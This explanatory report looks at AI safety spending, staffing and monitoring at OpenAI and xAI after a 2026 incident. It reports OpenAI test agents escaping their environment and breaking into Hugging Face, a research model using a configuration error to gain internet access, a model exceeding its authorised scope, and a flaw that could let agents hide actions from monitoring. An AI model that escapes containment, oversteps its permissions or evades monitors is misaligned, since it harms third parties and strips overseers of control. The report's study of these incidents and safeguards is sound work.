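OpenAI almost certainly spent more on safety after the break-ins, but it has published neither a safety budget nor a count of safety staff, and most of what outsiders know comes from the company itself. xAI doesn't appear to have announced comparable spending, delay or outside access.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They were apparently looking for material to help them with the test, and they coordinated with one another during the attack, according to wallstreet-online's *Amerikanische KI-Bosse für verlangsamte Entwicklung* (2026).

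### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI gave up or paid for the following between August and November:

| Cost | When | Known size | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models meant for release | Announced August 18 | Two weeks | OpenAI |
| Hold on its largest planned training run | Until August 28 | Not published | OpenAI |
| Monitoring of its riskiest work | Announced August 18 | About 20% more compute for the work covered | OpenAI |
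| No share offering in 2026 | Altman's interview of September 11 | Delay of unknown length | Altman |
| Pause in training and internal use of its most capable models | About September 20 to October 1 | 11 days | OpenAI |
| No public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Unknown | The Wall Street Journal |
| Outside assessors | Announced November 16 | Six people for four months from one group, six weeks on site from another | OpenAI and the assessors |

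In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on the newest models it meant to release. Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its research systems and attack them in tests. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It still launched a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3.

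OpenAI paused frontier model training in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

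The two pauses totaled 25 days, about 7 percent of a year, but OpenAI probably lost less than that. The August pause covered only some of its training, and the company ran smaller jobs and safety tests in the meantime. The pauses probably hurt OpenAI more by delaying new models than by leaving chips idle.

The evidence for the cancelled release is weaker. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Lost sales could be large, but OpenAI had other new models to sell. It published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26 and lists GPT-6.1 Sol among its latest models. A company with no fear of extinction might also have held Astra back, because a model that exceeds its instructions is a poor product.

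Postponing the share offering probably cost OpenAI the least. Altman gave safety as the reason, ynet (2026) reports. But a month earlier, chief financial officer Sarah Friar had told staff that OpenAI might list in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing strongly, according to StartupCafe. The announcement may therefore have ruled out an early listing that was already unlikely. OpenAI could also still raise billions privately, so postponing the offering didn't force it to give up funding for the sake of safety.

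### Why monitoring isn't the research OpenAI promised

OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute cost of the work it covers, and that it won't bill customers for this. If the figure is right, OpenAI is giving up computing power it could use to train models or serve paying customers, and the cost grows with the amount of work it monitors.

But the figure implies that monitoring uses less than a fifth of OpenAI's total compute. The system covers only the riskiest work, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have said what share of its compute that work uses. If the riskiest work takes 10 of every 100 units, monitoring adds 2 units. Even if OpenAI monitored everything, monitoring would add 20 units to every 100, which is a sixth of the new total.

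Monitoring could still use more compute than the whole 2023 pledge required. In the earlier invented example, OpenAI could have met the pledge with as little as 20 units over four years, and it used 2,700 units in the final year. Monitoring a tenth of that year's work would take 54 units.

Monitoring, however, helps OpenAI notice and stop misbehaviour by the agents it runs today, whereas Superalignment was preparing for AI much smarter than people, which might understand the monitoring system better than its designers do. Even perfect monitoring of today's agents might not bring OpenAI any closer to being ready for such AI.

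Monitoring agents overlaps somewhat with alignment research, because records of agents misbehaving are useful data for alignment researchers. OpenAI is letting outside assessors study some of these records. It might count monitoring towards its pledge of 20 percent of computing power under Altman's looser 2024 version, though not under the original.

A cost figure also doesn't measure how well the monitoring works. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. On October 22 they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards it uses, but they had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier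 AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### How much access do the outside assessors have?

On September 12, Amodei said Anthropic would permanently let independent observers into the company to assess its models during training. Altman replied within hours that OpenAI would do the same and promised the observers "employee-like access".

OpenAI named four groups in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16:

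- Apollo Research is investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot on site.
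- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, is helping OpenAI watch and correct models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had already set out the company's approach to outside testing eight months before the breach, but the scale has since grown. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face break-in and spent six days on site. That comes to at most 18 working days in total, whereas six people from Apollo working for four months would put in about 500.

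The assessors still have much less access than an employee does. Apollo's staff may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, and they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The assessors therefore can't easily discover a problem that nobody at OpenAI has chosen to show them.

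OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside researchers investigating the breach, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". OpenAI had recently fired Korbak and two other safety employees, so he has a reason to be critical, but the assessors' published terms support his point about access.

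The assessors have some protection against censorship. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unflattering. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

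As with its 2023 compute pledge, OpenAI made a sweeping public promise and then delivered something smaller. This time outsiders know what the company delivered, because Apollo and Transluce have published their terms, but outsiders can't check the pauses or the cost of monitoring in the same way.

### What xAI did

Musk publicly endorsed Amodei's call to slow down and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence for xAI, while Brockman signed for OpenAI. The signatories agreed to put internal controls on their most advanced models, create a team to check that the controls work, appoint an outside auditor and form an independent board committee. The accord has no penalties (Tesla Mag, *Accord sur la superintelligence*, 2026).

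The commitments became more definite in December. After meeting with SpaceX, OpenAI and the other signatories, the White House said the signatories had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026. They would aim to have the board committees meet to review compliance by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

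These are the only dated safety commitments xAI is known to have made since the breach. They could lead to real spending, but xAI could also meet them cheaply by giving the new job to its existing safety staff. The accord doesn't appear to set a minimum team size or a budget for the auditor. An independent committee may also struggle to restrain Musk, because his votes decide who sits on SpaceX's board.

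In October, Musk made a vaguer promise that his team would be much more careful with reinforcement learning in future, according to the Russian-language article *«Пытать суперинтеллект — не лучшая затея. Он может захотеть отомстить»* (2026). He said that records of Grok's reinforcement learning read as if someone were holding a gun to the model's head, and that torturing a superintelligence was perhaps unwise because it might want revenge. The promise relates to catastrophic risk, at least in Musk's view, but he doesn't seem to have committed any staff or money to it or set a date.

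xAI has scaled back some of its AI work, which could look like a slowdown for safety's sake. The reported reasons are commercial. In September it dropped its AI companions and moved engineers from another project to improving Grok's core abilities, as International Business Times UK reports. In November Musk said Anthropic wanted to rent considerably more of SpaceX's computing capacity, and a company that sells compute to a competitor isn't obviously slowing the industry down.

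The New York City Council hearings gave xAI a chance to describe any new safety work. Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google testified at the first hearing, which SpaceX missed. After SpaceX appeared at the second, Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the council's technology committee, said the company had been "unable to produce answers to basic questions", a phrase The Riverdale Press used as its headline. If the company had just expanded its safety team, it would have had good reason to say so there, although the government affairs manager it sent may not have known the figures.

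There is no public sign that xAI has added catastrophic-risk staff, set aside compute for monitoring, delayed a model or brought assessors inside the company because of the events of 2026. But xAI discloses little about its safety work, so it could have tightened its monitoring without telling anyone.

xAI may also have had less to fix. Its agents aren't known to have broken into another company's systems, and Musk reportedly shared data with his engineers showing that its AI was behind its competitors'. A weaker model may need less containment. Nor could SpaceX have matched OpenAI's postponed share offering, because it had already listed in June.

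### What moved OpenAI to spend more?

In August 2026, within a month of disclosing the break-in, OpenAI paused training and announced that it was paying for monitoring. Altman had been warning about AI for more than a decade by then, yet OpenAI hadn't given Superalignment much compute. His stated view of the odds also hadn't risen between the disclosure and these measures. He called them "very low" in July and declined to give a figure in September. His long-standing concern therefore can't explain the timing by itself.

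By then, OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, its models had become more capable, and the public had become alarmed. These changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Constantin reports that the breach and the August 7 test results for Astra both led to the August pause. Astra had played no part in the breach, but after the tests OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI might have slowed down over those results even without the attack on Hugging Face.

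In its own explanation, OpenAI stresses what its models can do. In August it wrote that stronger models are more dangerous to build and test, even inside the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The September pause is easier to explain because it directly followed another incident.

Outside pressure seems to have influenced OpenAI's promise of assessors more than its other safety measures. Altman made the promise only after Amodei had made a similar one, and OpenAI said the assessors would also support its commitments under the White House accord. The same month, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company put growth ahead of safety and that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But pressure can't fully explain the difference between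 the two companies, because xAI signed the same accord and hasn't visibly done as much, although its first deadline was still weeks away in early December.

OpenAI's choice of safety work also suggests that it was responding to the incidents. Most of the money and time went on containing and monitoring agents and fixing security flaws, which are the obvious responses to a break-in. OpenAI has had to tell more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so it would need better controls even if its leaders thought extinction impossible. Similarly, much of xAI's hiring after the Grok image scandal was for content safety. Both companies seem to have spent on preventing a repeat of their most recent failures.

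There is a good case that concern about safety mattered as well. A company that cared only about its reputation could have fixed the flaw, apologised and gone on training, but OpenAI twice stopped some of its most valuable work, apparently without any legal order. In a policy post that September, OpenAI said it would support international standards for deciding when AI development should slow or stop. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes (reproduced in Willison, 2026). But he also thought there was a strong argument for training smarter models quickly, to defend against dangerous AI.

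On this view, the leaders' existing fears determined how they interpreted the breach. Someone who had worried for years about losing control of AI would see agents escaping from a test as an early warning, while another executive might see an ordinary security failure. The breach also seems to have shaken Altman, even though his stated odds didn't rise. If it made him more afraid, belief-driven allocation would predict an increase in OpenAI's safety share.

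The incidents and the stronger models probably determined when OpenAI acted, and concern about AI's risks may have made its response bigger. xAI fits that explanation, because Musk has voiced plenty of concern but his company has had no known break-in to react to. However, this is only one case, and xAI's silence makes it weak evidence.

OpenAI's behaviour after the alarm fades will be better evidence of how much its leaders' concern matters. If Apollo's team started in November, its four months will end in March 2027. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to extend the assessments and widen access, possibly with fewer people watching and a share offering to prepare.

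## Does placing safety work inside product teams hide thin staffing, or excuse it?

It can do either. Engineers and researchers outside a safety team can do useful safety work that isn't counted in a headcount, so a company with few dedicated safety staff may be doing more than it seems. But a company that does almost no safety work can offer the same explanation, and outsiders rarely have the records to disprove it. Outsiders can check some evidence of OpenAI's embedded safety work, but very little of xAI's.

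### Musk's case against safety departments

Musk made his argument in February 2026, after The Verge quoted former employees who said safety was dead at xAI. In his reply, which thezvi reproduces in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, Musk wrote that everyone's job is safety, and that this was better than "some fake department with no power to assuage the concerns of outsiders". He added that Tesla makes the safest car and SpaceX the safest rocket, both without a safety team, and that NASA trusts SpaceX's Dragon capsule more than any other spacecraft to carry astronauts.

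He has a point about fake departments, since a company can set up a safety team to reassure journalists and regulators and then ignore it. Other engineers may take less care because they think safety is somebody else's job. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team, which included a famous co-founder of the company, but the team reportedly got a small fraction of it.

But if a safety team has no power, the company could also give it some. As thezvi points out, security, recruiting and documentation are everyone's job too, but companies still employ specialists in them.

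Musk's reply also raises the question of whether xAI's former safety team was fake. When Norman Mu, one of the team's leaders, left, he credited it with the company's first risk management framework, first model cards and first rounds of safety training. Either the team was fake and xAI's safety documents from 2025 deserve less trust, or xAI had just lost most of the people who did its visible safety work.

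### The safety units at SpaceX and Tesla

For years, SpaceX has had people whose main job is safety. Koenigsmann (2018), in *Statement of Dr. Hans Koenigsmann*, told a congressional subcommittee that he led Build and Flight Reliability at SpaceX. This organisation managed mission assurance, the checks meant to ensure that a flight succeeds, from early design to launch. SpaceX also had system safety experts who worked out how parts could fail and how likely that was. An outside panel that included former astronauts and NASA officials had been reviewing the safety of its crew flights since 2012.

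SpaceX had a "director of system safety, risk and reliability" in 2018, according to Insurance Business' *Michael Lutomski, Director of system safety, risk and reliability, Space Exploration Technology*. That title counts against defending Musk on the grounds that none of this was called a safety team.

Under Koenigsmann's successor, William Gerstenmaier, SpaceX's reliability organisation gave "an independent assessment of launch risks" and also helped engineers develop the rockets, according to *William Gerstenmaier Vice President, Build and Flight Reliability SpaceX*, a speaker profile from the American aerospace institute AIAA. Gerstenmaier also served as chief engineer on some missions. SpaceX therefore had both specialists and shared responsibility for safety.

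SpaceX's customers and regulators also check its work, whereas xAI doesn't need a license from any American agency to release a new version of Grok. A few of SpaceX's turbopumps, which feed propellant to the engines, developed small cracks. NASA and the Air Force accepted the cracks for satellite launches, but NASA wanted them eliminated before astronauts flew, and Koenigsmann testified that SpaceX changed the design. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required investigations after several Starship test flights. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the company led the investigations itself but couldn't fly again until the FAA was satisfied about public safety.

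The evidence on Tesla is thinner. thezvi notes that Tesla has an Environmental, Health & Safety team, but teams with that name usually handle worker safety and pollution. Tesla's crash laboratory is more relevant. InsideEVs reproduces Tesla's description of the engineers who work there, and CarBuzz's *Watch a Tesla and Silverado Crash in Spectacular Fashion* quotes one, whom it calls a safety engineer. It is unclear how many people do this work. Tesla's cars score very well in official crash tests, though that doesn't make them the safest on the road.

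Even if Musk were right about both companies, cars and rockets would be poor guides to catastrophic AI risk. Tesla learns how collisions happen from billions of miles of driving data, according to its *Engineered for Safety*. SpaceX had run more than 5,600 engine tests by 2018. When failures are frequent and easy to see, ordinary engineers can learn from them and fix the product, but nobody can learn to prevent human extinction by studying earlier cases. The comparison works better for content safety, where failures are common and public, but xAI's record is worst there.

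SpaceX's safety record also looks worse away from the launch pad. In 2023 Reuters documented at least 600 previously unreported workplace injuries at the company, including amputations and one death. Claims Journal reports that some employees blamed a lax safety culture and Musk's sense of urgency about reaching space. SpaceX has defended its record in court filings and elsewhere. Without an injury rate, the total can't show that SpaceX was more dangerous than similar manufacturers, but it does suggest that making safety everyone's job failed to protect some workers.

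### OpenAI's case for integration

OpenAI made a more modest argument when it dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024. It said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm, The Information reported that month. Several AI safety experts told the publication that keeping the team separate might have been a problem all along, partly because separation can create "an us-versus-them dynamic".

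A safety researcher who works alongside the people training a model can spot a problem and suggest a change before anyone has set a release date. A separate team may first see the model when it is nearly finished, and any objection then means a delay. Embedded researchers can also add experiments to training that is going ahead anyway, so they may need fewer chips of their own. That could have helped the Superalignment researchers, because managers routinely refused their requests for extra compute.

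Placing safety work inside product teams makes most sense for testing and correcting the next model. Superalignment was preparing for AI that didn't exist yet, and work with no deadline is easy to put off when a colleague needs help with a release. Researchers will put it off more often the closer they sit to the product.

The us-versus-them problem may also have had less to do with safety researchers being on a separate team than with how compute was divided. If so, dissolving the team would end the quarrel without giving safety research any more compute. It would also make a shortage harder to see, because no team would be left to complain about it.

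The Information also saw good reason to be sceptical of OpenAI's motives. The new structure seemed to give more power directly to Altman. OpenAI had just set up its Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its members were Altman and three other directors, who made up half of that board. Altman left the committee that September.

### Counting people who work on safety part-time

The usual way to count part-time work is in full-time equivalents, which add up everyone's hours and divide by a full working week. Take an invented company with 1,000 employees:

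| How the company organises safety | People involved | Time each spends on safety | Full-time equivalent | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated team | 30 | All of it | 30 | 3% |
| Embedded, with a serious commitment | 400 | A tenth | 40 | 4% |
| Embedded, with a token commitment | 400 | A fiftieth | 8 | 0.8% |

If 400 engineers each spend four hours of a 40-hour week on safety, together they do the work of 40 full-time staff, more than a dedicated 30-person team would do. If they each spend 48 minutes, they do the work of eight, about a quarter of what that team would do. In either case, the company could truthfully say that 400 engineers work on safety, even with nobody in a safety department. The company itself may not know how much time they spend, since few engineers record their hours that precisely.

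Musk's claim that "everyone's job is safety" at xAI sets an even lower bar, because it is compatible with either a small or a large safety effort. Kim said the company had 200 technical employees when he worked there. If each spent 36 minutes a week on safety, together they would match a dedicated team of three. To match a team of 24, roughly what a rival with "dozens" of safety staff might have, each would need to spend almost five hours a week.

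At OpenAI, the same arithmetic could make a reorganisation look worse than it was. Suppose the 25 people left in Superalignment had all moved to other research teams but still spent half their time on the same problem. The number of dedicated staff would fall from 25 to zero, but the work would fall by only half. If they each spent just a tenth of their time on it, the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff would remain.

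Counting full-time equivalents can also overstate what embedded safety work achieves. A biologist who spends a 40-hour week testing whether a model helps with weapons can do things that 50 software engineers with 48 minutes each can't, though the total hours are the same. Short stretches of time are enough to follow a checklist or report something odd, but not to design a difficult experiment.

The total also depends on what counts as safety. If safety is everyone's job, a company can count nearly any work as safety. For example, an engineer who fixes a bug that made Grok insult people could log the time as safety or as ordinary product work.

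### Lessons from the space shuttle and nuclear submarines

The best-known evidence on whether safety staff should be independent comes from American spaceflight. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven crew members. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised against launching because they feared that cold would stop the rubber seals in the boosters from working. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials challenged the advice.

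In 1986, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference about whether to launch. At the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the person who oversaw development of the shuttle's hardware. NASA had also cut its safety staff. The commission recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to the head of NASA.

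The Morton Thiokol engineers who warned against launching Challenger behaved as Musk would want. They saw the danger and spoke up, even though they weren't in a safety department. Making safety everyone's job helped someone notice the problem, but the people who noticed it had no power to stop the launch.

NASA created the safety office, but in February 2003 it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and another seven people. Foam had struck the wing during launch. Engineers asked for pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't try to get them. The investigation board found that managers had been under pressure to meet a February 2004 date for the International Space Station, and that the shuttle's safety staff depended on funding from the programme they were supposed to check.

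Columbia therefore partly supports Musk's complaint, because NASA had a safety department that was too weak to do its job. But the board wanted to give that department its own resources rather than abolish it. It also wanted a separate technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, to decide on any exception to the engineering rules.

The same board praised Naval Reactors, which runs the nuclear reactors on American warships and submarines. Its director, Admiral Frank Bowman, told Congress in 2003 that safety there was part of everyone's work rather than the job of a separate department. That sounds much like Musk's position. The programme reports no reactor accident since its first submarine went to sea in 1955.

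Naval Reactors, however, gives its embedded staff unusual protection. Its director normally serves for eight years and controls the technology from design to disposal. Its representatives at shipyards report to headquarters, not to the yard trying to finish a ship on time. Integration probably works there because the people responsible for safety also have authority over the technology, and a commander in a hurry can't overrule them.

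These are only three cases, and reactors and shuttles change far more slowly than AI models. Still, the cases suggest that safety staff's authority and independence from the schedule matter more than whether a company has something called a safety department.

### Five tests of embedded safety work

Outsiders can't watch engineers work, but they can look for signs that a company takes embedded safety seriously.

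Someone should be answerable when safety work fails, even if everyone contributes to it. OpenAI has such a person for current dangers, because its specialists in particular risks report to Saachi Jain, the interim head of safety systems. It is less clear who is responsible for controlling AI smarter than people, which used to be Superalignment's job. xAI's framework provides for "risk owners", but the company doesn't appear to have named anyone to replace Ba as head of safety. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) reports that Musk reorganised the company in February 2026 around the Grok chatbot, coding, the Imagine video product and a software project called Macrohard. The Verge found no safety team on the new organisation chart.

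Engineers also need protected time for safety, because deadlines will otherwise use it up. Neither company has published a rule that guarantees this time. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave staff some of it by stopping competing work. xAI's incentives discourage setting time aside. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told staff in February, and by August he was reportedly asking engineers to justify their use of chips. An engineer who wanted an afternoon and some chips to test Grok for deception might struggle to defend the request.

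The strongest test is whether safety staff can stop a release. The Information reported that xAI published a safety policy in August 2025 and then broke it by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, had spotted the violation in xAI's own documents. Either nobody at xAI compared the model with the policy before release, or the person who did couldn't stop it. A former employee also told The Verge that engineers sent changes straight to users and that for a long time no human reviewed them. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Musk's plan for rival companies to review one another's models, with government as a last resort. But Musk doesn't need his rivals' agreement to give someone at xAI the power to block a release.

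OpenAI does better here, since it paused training twice and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But Altman may have agreed with each of those decisions, so they don't show that safety staff can force the company to stop. A delay that safety staff imposed over his objection would be better evidence, but none is publicly known. Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India showed that a launch could bypass OpenAI's internal safety board.

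Published test results at least show that someone did the tests. OpenAI has long issued safety reports with its major models. xAI's report for Grok 4 came weeks late, although Musk had called AI more "dangerous than nukes", as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In September 2026, xAI launched Grok 4.7 with changes that *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes as safety upgrades. But even detailed test results don't show how many people worked on them or whether they had enough time.

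Separate reporting lines matter because a manager with a product to release has a reason to ignore bad news about it. Ba ran both research and safety at xAI. If Kim's allegations are true, Ba fired Kim before he could take his warnings to the company's leaders. NASA made a similar mistake before the Challenger disaster by having some safety staff report to the managers whose work they checked.

OpenAI moved closer to that arrangement in July 2026, when it put safety and research under one vice president, Mia Glaese. It still has a board committee outside that chain of command. The committee can't follow every experiment, but it gives safety staff another place to take a warning if they can reach it without going through Glaese or Altman.

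### Which explanation fits each company?

Placing safety work inside product teams probably hides some of it at OpenAI. Some former Superalignment researchers reportedly joined teams where they could continue similar projects, which is a reason to doubt low estimates of OpenAI's safety effort but not enough to support a high one.

At xAI, embedding looks more like an excuse. Musk offered his argument after the best-known safety staff had left, not as part of a plan to move them into product teams. That same month, xAI was advertising jobs on its safety team, which would make little sense if such teams were useless. Some of its engineers surely do safety work, since somebody has to maintain the filters that block questions about weapons. But nothing xAI has published shows that this work involves more people than the two or three safety staff it reportedly had before.

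The White House accord may soon test Musk's position. By signing it, he committed xAI to an internal team that checks its safety controls, which is hard to reconcile with his dismissal of safety departments. The outside auditor could also resolve much of the counting problem by asking a random sample of engineers at each company what safety work they did the previous week and checking their answers against the work they produced.

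## Why might a leader who fears extinction fund little safety work?

How much safety work a leader should fund depends on the odds of catastrophe, what the work achieves, what it costs and how much of the loss the leader takes into account. In a simple model, even a large change in the odds has a modest effect on the number of people worth hiring.

### A model of belief and spending

Suppose a leader thinks that without any safety work, AI has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. The catastrophe would cost L dollars, and he takes a fraction θ of that loss into account. θ is 1 if he cares about everyone's losses as much as his own, and close to zero if he thinks only about his own company.

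Each unit of safety work, here one employee for a year, costs c. With s employees the risk falls to p·e^(−ks), where k measures how effective they are. If k is 0.01, each employee removes about 1 percent of the remaining risk. The leader wants to minimise the expected loss, as he weighs it, plus the cost of the staff:

θLp·e^(−ks) + cs

He should keep hiring as long as one more employee reduces the expected loss by more than c. That reduction is about kθLp·e^(−ks), which shrinks with every hire. Setting it equal to c and solving for s gives the best number of employees:

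s = (1/k)·ln(θLpk/c)

If θLpk is at most c, even the first safety employee costs more than the leader thinks the work is worth, so the leader's best choice is to hire none.

Doubling p adds only (ln 2)/k employees, or about 69 if k is 0.01, because p is inside the logarithm. Those extra employees halve the risk, which cancels the doubling. The table uses k = 0.01 and an invented cost of $1 million per employee.

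| Loss as the leader weighs it (θL) | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| $100 billion | 230 | 461 | 530 |
| $10 trillion | 691 | 921 | 990 |

A leader who thinks extinction is 1 percent likely and values the loss at $10 trillion should hire more safety staff than one who thinks it is 20 percent likely and values the loss at $100 billion. Leaders' stated risk estimates are therefore a poor guide to which of them should have the bigger safety team.

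But the model doesn't easily justify a team of three. With these values of k and c, a leader who put the odds of extinction at 15 percent would stop at three people only if he valued the loss at about $690 million. That is roughly a tenth of what SpaceX's AI segment lost in 2025, and an absurdly low value to put on human extinction. If the leader is sincere, something else must explain such a small team.

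The model leaves out a lot. It gives an ideal number of safety staff, while belief-driven allocation is about shares, so a company that grew tenfold would keep the same ideal team and have a tenth of the safety share. It treats p as a risk that the company's own staff can reduce, although much of the danger may come from competitors. It assumes that the first employee is the most useful, but a team may need a dozen people before it can test an AI model properly. It also assumes one decision-maker who knows all these values and is willing to put a price on extinction.

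### Is the concern for show?

A leader may privately think extinction is much less likely than he says in public. If so, he will probably give stronger warnings when they help his business, and fund safety work that outsiders can see.

Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI allowed lawyers to question him under oath about his sincerity. He testified for more than seven hours over three days in April 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. He told the court in Oakland, California, that he had long had "extreme concerns" about AI, as WTOP News' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports.

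OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk worried most about safety when somebody else was in control. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever said that Musk's 2015 meeting with President Obama was about AI safety. Lopatto and Robertson (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, add that Savitt asked whether Musk had ever posted about AI regulation on X. Musk couldn't say offhand, which proves little because he posts so often.

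Savitt also asked what Musk knew about OpenAI's safety protocols, and Musk answered that OpenAI couldn't be safe because it sought a profit. When Savitt mentioned OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the safety report that accompanies a model, Musk smiled and asked, "Why would it be a card?" He may only have been teasing Savitt, but xAI calls its own equivalent a model card.

Zico Kolter, the OpenAI director who chairs its safety committee, later testified in court that about 200 people work on safety there, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). This public figure is more recent than the 2024 counts, but it includes people who build guardrails for current products, write rules for how models should behave and investigate misuse, so it doesn't show how many work on catastrophic risk. Kolter said other teams were doing some of the research that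 had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

Another witness, OpenAI's chief futurist Joshua Achiam, testified that Musk called him a "jackass" at a company-wide meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to AI safety, according to MLex, a legal news service. Musk had already told the court that he might have used the word, but only in the sense of "don't be a jackass", according to AIChief's *Elon Musk’s worst enemy in court is Elon Musk*.

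The jury heard little about xAI's safety record. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that "issues of extinction are excluded", which stopped Musk's lawyers from questioning their expert witness about them. She said that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). She also pointed out that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks.

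Because Musk had contrasted the motives of for-profit and nonprofit companies, the judge allowed a few questions about xAI on that subject, but none about the safety details of any particular product. Savitt therefore had little chance to ask why xAI had so few safety staff or how it had tested Grok. The jury sided with OpenAI in May, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict didn't settle whether his fear of extinction was sincere.

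Musk had described xAI's safety record more favourably in a deposition in September 2025. The Indian Express' *‘Grok hasn’t driven anyone to suicide, ChatGPT has’* (2026) reports that he said nobody had killed themselves because of Grok, while "apparently they have because of ChatGPT". He was referring to allegations in lawsuits against OpenAI. Even if the allegations are true, a chatbot with far fewer users will tend to have fewer such cases. At the trial, Musk said xAI had a "very small market share", according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself ‘a fool’ on the stand*. His comparison also doesn't cover weapons or loss of control.

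The best evidence that Musk isn't pretending to fear extinction is that he gave money to OpenAI when it was a nonprofit. He put the total at $38 million in court, far less than the $1 billion he had once said he might give, but still a large gift for someone who didn't care about the risk. A leader who wanted only to look concerned would also have good reason to set up a visible safety team and publish impressive reports, since both cost little for an AI company, but xAI did neither for most of 2025.

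The explanation fits OpenAI better, because its compute pledge helped it recruit and keep researchers even though it delivered little of the compute. But the leaders of its Superalignment team fought hard for more resources, so some people at OpenAI clearly meant what the company said.

### Is being first the safeguard?

In August 2026, Musk gave his own reason for building a technology he fears. He told staff at Cursor, a coding start-up, that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. He was speaking in a video meeting on the day SpaceX announced it had completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor.

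Musk also reportedly said that AI models were sure to become too advanced for people to control, and that SpaceX therefore had to build the technology before other companies did. Pearl (2026) relays this in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* from The Information's account, which is based on five unnamed insiders. This is a summary of what he said and may not capture his exact reasoning. But the prediction is consistent with his statement to The Economist a month earlier that humans would no longer be in control within ten years.

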